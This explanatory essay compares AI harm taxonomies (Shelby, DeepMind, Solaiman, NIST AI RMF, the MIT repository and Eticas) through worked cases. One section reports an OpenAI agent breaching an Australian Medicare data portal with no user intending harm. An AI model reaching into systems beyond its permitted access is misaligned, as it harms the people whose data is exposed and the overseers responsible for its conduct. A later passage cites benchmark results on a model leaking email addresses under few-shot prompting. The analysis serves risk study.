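- Marie-Therese Png contributed to both environmental sections of the Solaiman framework. Shelby's team had already used quotations from Png's 2022 paper on AI governance to illustrate environmental and macro socio-economic harms.
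- Su Lin Blodgett, another of Solaiman's co-authors, helped write an earlier taxonomy of harms in image tagging. Shelby's team took the names of its representational sub-types from it.
- Blodgett and Hal Daumé III, who is also a co-author of the Solaiman framework, helped to improve the Shelby paper.

NIST's main link to this group is a 2022 report on bias in AI. Both the Shelby and Solaiman teams cite it, and Solaiman's team thanks one of its authors, Apostol Vassilev, for comments on drafts. Shelby's team also looked to NIST for sources. But in the executive summary of the AI RMF 1.0, NIST takes its definitions from international bodies such as the OECD and cites none of the three research papers. NIST's framework is probably the most independent of the four.

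The teams also relied on the same earlier research. On environmental harm, for instance, both DeepMind and Solaiman cite a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum on the energy that language models use. If that paper had badly overstated the problem, both frameworks might well have an environmental heading anyway. Agreement between frameworks is weaker evidence when they share sources, because it could easily occur even if the original claim were wrong.

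If the research that all four teams read has little on some harm, all four lists may omit it, and comparing the lists will not reveal the omission.

The agreement between the frameworks still has some value as evidence. Solaiman's team knew the earlier taxonomies but gave allocative harm no heading, so they were not simply copying. Many entries also have direct evidence. One study that Shelby's team cites found that speech recognition systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. This is good evidence of unequal performance, however many frameworks have a heading for it.

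### The ordered revision of the AI RMF

The AI RMF column may soon change. On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the framework. These topics touch at least five rows of the table:

- Misinformation affects false information, and the part of malicious use that concerns disinformation.
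- DEI affects stereotyping and bias, and unequal performance. It could also affect lost opportunities, where the cause is discrimination.
- Climate change affects the environment.

The administration presented the change as a matter of free speech. It argued in the plan that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI systems, and that the systems the government buys should reflect truth rather than a social agenda.

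How much will change depends on how literally NIST takes the instruction. NIST uses none of the three terms in the framework's executive summary, writing instead of "inequitable" outcomes, sustainability and harm to the planet, so a narrow revision could leave the summary unchanged. The clearest target in the main text is a passage under the Govern function where NIST asks organizations to prioritize diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce, but this concerns who manages the risks, not a type of harm. A broad revision might also remove harmful bias from the traits of a trustworthy system. The headings for false information are only in the 2024 profile, which the instruction does not mention.

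Critics can fairly object that deleting the words from the NIST framework does nothing about the problems they describe. A speech recognizer that gets nearly twice as many words wrong for Black speakers would be just as inaccurate, and a company that takes its checklist from NIST might be less likely to test for the disparity. Organizations would also have to look elsewhere for guidance on subjects that the other three frameworks all cover.

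The NIST framework is voluntary, however, so companies could keep testing for bias. People who don't want officials to define misinformation also have a reasonable concern, since Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal agreement on what it is.

NIST would still do some work on false content. According to NIST, the same plan asks it to consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline, and to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Neither task covers the ordinary case of a chatbot giving someone bad medical information.

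As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a revised AI RMF, so version 1.0 is probably still the current edition. NIST listed the revision among its future work in March, and in August it still had a notice on the framework's website that the revision was in progress. As of September 30, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), its regularly updated page on AI, linked to the framework and to a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Citations of the framework should give the version number, because NIST warns that its web pages may change as new versions come out.

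## Differences in what is classified and for what purpose

The four frameworks have similar headings but classify different kinds of things under them. Each suits a different reader making a different decision.

| | What it sorts | Intended users | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby taxonomy | Harms, as people experience them | Practitioners who may know very little about harms | Which harms to look for in a product, and who might suffer them |
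| DeepMind report | Risks of a language model, observed or anticipated | Developers and researchers working on language models | Which risks to work on, and at what stage to intervene |
| Solaiman framework | Impacts that someone can evaluate | Researchers and developers; outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults); policymakers | What to test, and how |
| AI RMF | Possible events, each with a likelihood and a magnitude | Organizations that build or use AI | Which risks to deal with first, and whether to go ahead |

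The last row needs a qualification. NIST tells organizations to assess events in this way, but its framework mostly sorts activities, such as mapping and measuring. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that the NIST framework's unit of analysis is an organization's risk-management process, not a model's behavior under testing. That seems right, since a company could follow the process carefully and still have a model that works badly for some people.

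### One speech recognizer, four readings

The speech recognition study that Shelby and colleagues cite is a good test case, though it is several years old and may not describe current systems. Its word error rate, which is wrong, missing or added words divided by words spoken, was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. In a 200-word message, that is about 70 errors for Black speakers and 38 for white speakers.

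A product team using the Shelby taxonomy would record a quality-of-service harm, then ask how the errors affect people. In one study the Shelby paper quotes, a speaker said that a garbled message conveyed the opposite of what they meant and wasted someone else's time. The team would also ask where people will use the product. In a video job application, poor speech recognition could lose someone the job, which adds an allocative harm. Errors in court transcripts come under political and civic harms. But the taxonomy doesn't help the team decide how large a performance gap is acceptable, and the team could finish its review without measuring anything.

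The DeepMind report covers language models, so it applies to a speech recognizer only by analogy. A developer whose recognizer makes more errors for Black speakers would classify the problem as worse performance for some languages and groups, then look for the cause. If the training recordings include few Black speakers, adding more might address it. The developer would learn much less from the report about what it is like for a speaker to repeat a sentence four times.

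An evaluator using the Solaiman framework would record disparate performance and want separate results for more groups, such as Black women and Black men. The evaluator might also question the use of word error rate, which counts a missing "um" as much as a missing "not", although losing "not" can reverse the meaning of a message. The evaluator can do all this before anyone has chosen an application, but the results won't show where the speech recognizer will be used, such as in a music player or a courtroom.

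A company using the AI RMF would identify specific events the gap could cause, such as an emergency line mishearing an address, and consider how likely and how bad each would be. The same error rates might be tolerable in a music player but unacceptable on an emergency line. The weakness is that the company decides how much risk to tolerate, while the speakers who bear the risk may have no say.

### A breach that no user intended

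In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No user had intended harm. The government did not hear about the breach until September, Information Age reported in November 2026 in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

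This case is hard to classify as malicious use. DeepMind's category of that name covers people who use a model to do harm, and no one did that here. Someone could call the agent itself malicious, but they would have to establish what it was trying to do, which is much harder than establishing what it did.

The breach might fit under DeepMind's information hazards instead. But the privacy risks in that category mainly concern what a model reveals from its training data or infers about someone, whereas this agent got into another organization's system. The DeepMind team left out capabilities that were several years away in 2021, which probably included agents like this one.

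Classifying by damage works better. Shelby and colleagues count undesirable flows of private information and breaches of security as privacy violations, and neither requires bad intentions. If the agent reached people's records, the breach is a privacy violation. Under their taxonomy, damage to how a nation's institutions or services function is also a political and civic harm, which could apply even if the agent read no records.

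Shelby's taxonomy defines harm as a lived experience, however, which is a problem when people don't know what has happened to them. People with data in the portal presumably knew nothing about the breach between June and September, so a strict reading of the definition might imply that they were not harmed until the news came out, which seems wrong.

The breach also fits the Solaiman framework, under privacy in its categories about people and society. The framework's privacy tests for base systems are less useful here because they mainly check for memorized training data, so a model could pass them and still break into a portal.

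The AI RMF fits this case best because an organization can use it to record harm to the people whose data was in the portal, to the Australian government and to OpenAI, without deciding whether anyone intended it. The organization can also treat the breach as evidence of how likely further breaches are. This one had minor effects, but the next might not. The three-month delay looks like a failure of responsibilities and procedures, which the Govern function covers.

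It helps to record the cause of an incident separately from the damage, because two breaches with identical damage may need quite different fixes to prevent a repeat. If a criminal had used the agent to break in, OpenAI could have banned the account. Because no user meant harm, the remedy is more likely to involve limiting what the agent can access and monitoring what it does.

### The MIT repository: cause and domain

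*The AI risk repository*, in the March 2026 version by Peter Slattery of MIT and nine co-authors, does record the two separately. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Where a source gave enough detail, the team labelled each risk in two ways:

- **By cause:** whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. "Other" covers mixed and unclear cases.
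- **By domain:** one of seven areas of harm or hazard, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains.

The domains were based on DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy. The most common risks that did not fit it concerned AI safety failures, security weaknesses in AI systems, and competition or poor governance, so the team added a seventh domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations. One subdomain covers systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, and the Medicare breach may belong there.

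The repository's figures also show how closely malicious use is tied to human intent. In the three misuse subdomains, 82% to 89% of the risks were presented as intentional and 72% to 81% as caused by humans. For privacy, only 13% were presented as intentional and 55% as unintentional. Privacy is therefore a better place to start looking for precedents for the Medicare breach.

Slattery's team coded all three research papers. It also coded a NIST document from 2024, which is probably the generative AI profile.

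| | Subdomains covered, of 24 | Misuse subdomains, of 3 | Risks before deployment | Risks in the AI system safety domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby taxonomy | 10 | 2 | No | No |
| DeepMind report | 13 | 3 | No | No |
| Solaiman framework | 9 | 0 | Yes | No |
| NIST, 2024 | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

All four documents covered slightly more subdomains than the median of eight. The AI RMF 1.0 itself is not among the 74 documents, probably because the team excluded documents about how to assess risks rather than which risks exist.

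The frameworks differ in the deployment column because they classify different things. Shelby's team counted only harms from systems in operation, and DeepMind's researchers left out most risks from training. Solaiman's team included the people who label training data, so some of the impacts it covered occur before anyone uses the system.

The zero for misuse in the Solaiman row is misleading, because the framework discusses disinformation, surveillance and weapons under broader headings such as concentration of authority. Slattery's team gave each risk only its most relevant subdomain, so these subjects were probably counted under the centralization of power. Shelby's macro socio-economic harms include unemployment and worsening conditions for workers, but the taxonomy has no mark for inequality and job quality, possibly for a similar reason.

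One reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. A blank in the repository is therefore fairly weak evidence that a framework leaves something out.

The repository also draws on the Shelby taxonomy to define unequal performance. The definition mentions reduced benefits, increased effort and alienation, which are nearly identical to Shelby's three quality-of-service sub-types, and the longer description cites the Shelby paper for all three. Only 16% of the documents cover unequal performance, so the Shelby taxonomy supplied detail on this subject that most other frameworks could not.

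### Can anyone assess a model before its use is known?

Shelby and colleagues think people anticipate harms best with a specific use in mind, because they can then consider the setting, the communities affected and what the technology allows people to do. Solaiman and colleagues argue that testing a base system, which has no specific use yet, is still worthwhile, partly because it can reveal patterns that would be unacceptable in any context.

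The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Shelby's team accepts that some harms come with the type of model. For example, text reflects social inequalities, so a system trained on it will probably contain representational harms unless someone intervenes. The team also recognizes that practitioners may have to anticipate harms before a system has users or even a prototype. At that stage, they can use the taxonomy as a list of topics to consider.

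Solaiman's team links each base-system category to at least one category about people and society, so a test result can help evaluators decide what to check after deployment. The team also warns that evaluations cannot justify using generative AI in ways that violate people's rights. For example, a face generator might perform equally well for every ethnic group and still be unacceptable as a tool for making sexual images of real people.

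The two cases above suggest doing both kinds of assessment. Researchers could measure the speech recognizers' error rates without knowing how the recognizers would be used, but how much the errors matter depends on that use. Similarly, a developer can test whether an agent respects access limits before releasing it, but the test environment may not include anything much like a Medicare portal.

### Should anyone rank the harms?

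NIST expects organizations to prioritize their risks, but Shelby and colleagues deliberately do not rank harms and encourage practitioners to look at how one harm contributes to another. For example, a person misheard by a speech recognition system might have to do extra work, lose access to a service and miss out on a job as a result. A team that scored these harms separately could record three minor problems instead of one serious one.

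The MIT repository does not rank risks either, because it could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. It describes this as a limitation and calls for other researchers to assess likelihood and severity so that people can decide what to work on first.

The best argument for ranking is that a team with limited time will fix something first whether or not it has discussed the order. If it hasn't, the choice may depend on which problem is easiest to measure or who argues hardest. Ranking therefore seems hard to avoid for a particular product, but a general ranking of categories is much less useful. Privacy violations, for example, are not always worse than stereotypes, because both range from trivial to devastating.

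### Is a catalog useful without measurements?

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* treats evaluating the harms in existing taxonomies as a separate area of research. It describes social impact evaluations for generative systems as sparse and covering too few of the risks.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues go further. They work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, and they say almost all of the 74 or more existing taxonomies stop at the catalog. In their view, a taxonomy that nobody can turn into tests is useful, but as a glossary and not as a method of auditing. They demonstrate the missing steps on one risk, the leaking of personal information:

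1. They choose one way in which the leak can happen. Here, someone enters personal data into a model's context, and the model later reveals it to another person.
2. They choose a metric, which is the share of trials in which the data appears in the model's output.
3. They take results for increasingly difficult tests from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. An early version of GPT-4 disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no examples of disclosure, 51% with one example, and 84% with three.
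4. They convert each rate to a severity from 0 to 5, giving 1, 4 and 5.
5. They base the grade on the worst result. The model gets an E, the lowest grade, and a "systemic" flag because more than one test went badly.

The average disclosure rate of 45% would, on its own, hide the most useful finding, which is that the model protected the data by default but stopped doing so under fairly light pressure. The severity thresholds also depend on how the leak happens. The top severity starts at a 60% disclosure rate for data that someone has entered into the model's context, but at 30% for data memorized in training, because the user doesn't know that the model holds the information. The distinction is sensible, but the exact numbers are a judgment and are presented as a first attempt.

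This shows that a catalog entry can be turned into a measurement, at least when the risk is easy to count, as with email addresses appearing in the output. It is much less clear what an auditor would count for cultural harms. The figures come from a published benchmark, not an audit of a product in use, and the model is too old for them to be a good guide to current ones. The company has run the full process on only some privacy and fairness risks. It also keeps most of its test designs and thresholds private, so outsiders can check the worked example but not the whole method.

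Designing a taxonomy for testing also changes its categories. Galdon Clavell's team splits a risk in two if it needs two test methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together. It treats poor service for some groups and unequal access to opportunities as two forms of one risk, worse outcomes for protected groups. In the Shelby taxonomy, these are quality-of-service and allocative harms, two of the five main categories. Combining them may be convenient for an auditor comparing outcomes between groups, but having to repeat a voice command is a very different experience from being unable to get a mortgage.

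Shelby and colleagues gave no rules for evaluating harms because practitioners' standpoints and challenges differ. Someone writing a general policy may only need the term "representational harm", while an engineer building a test set needs to know which kind of erasure to look for. A single required metric would probably suit one of them badly.

Wang and colleagues' disability study and *Measuring What Matters* give this position some support, because both used the taxonomy's categories without needing metrics from Shelby's team.

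Galdon Clavell's team compared its own taxonomy with NIST's list of 12 generative AI risks and found that its taxonomy covered seven directly and four partially. It had no category for intellectual property, a gap the team could not have found by testing models against its own categories. The team now advises users to look elsewhere for coverage of that risk.

Catalogs of ways to reduce AI risks have a similar limitation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 of them, taken from 47 documents, and sorts them by who should act and when. It does not show which ones organizations use or how well they work.
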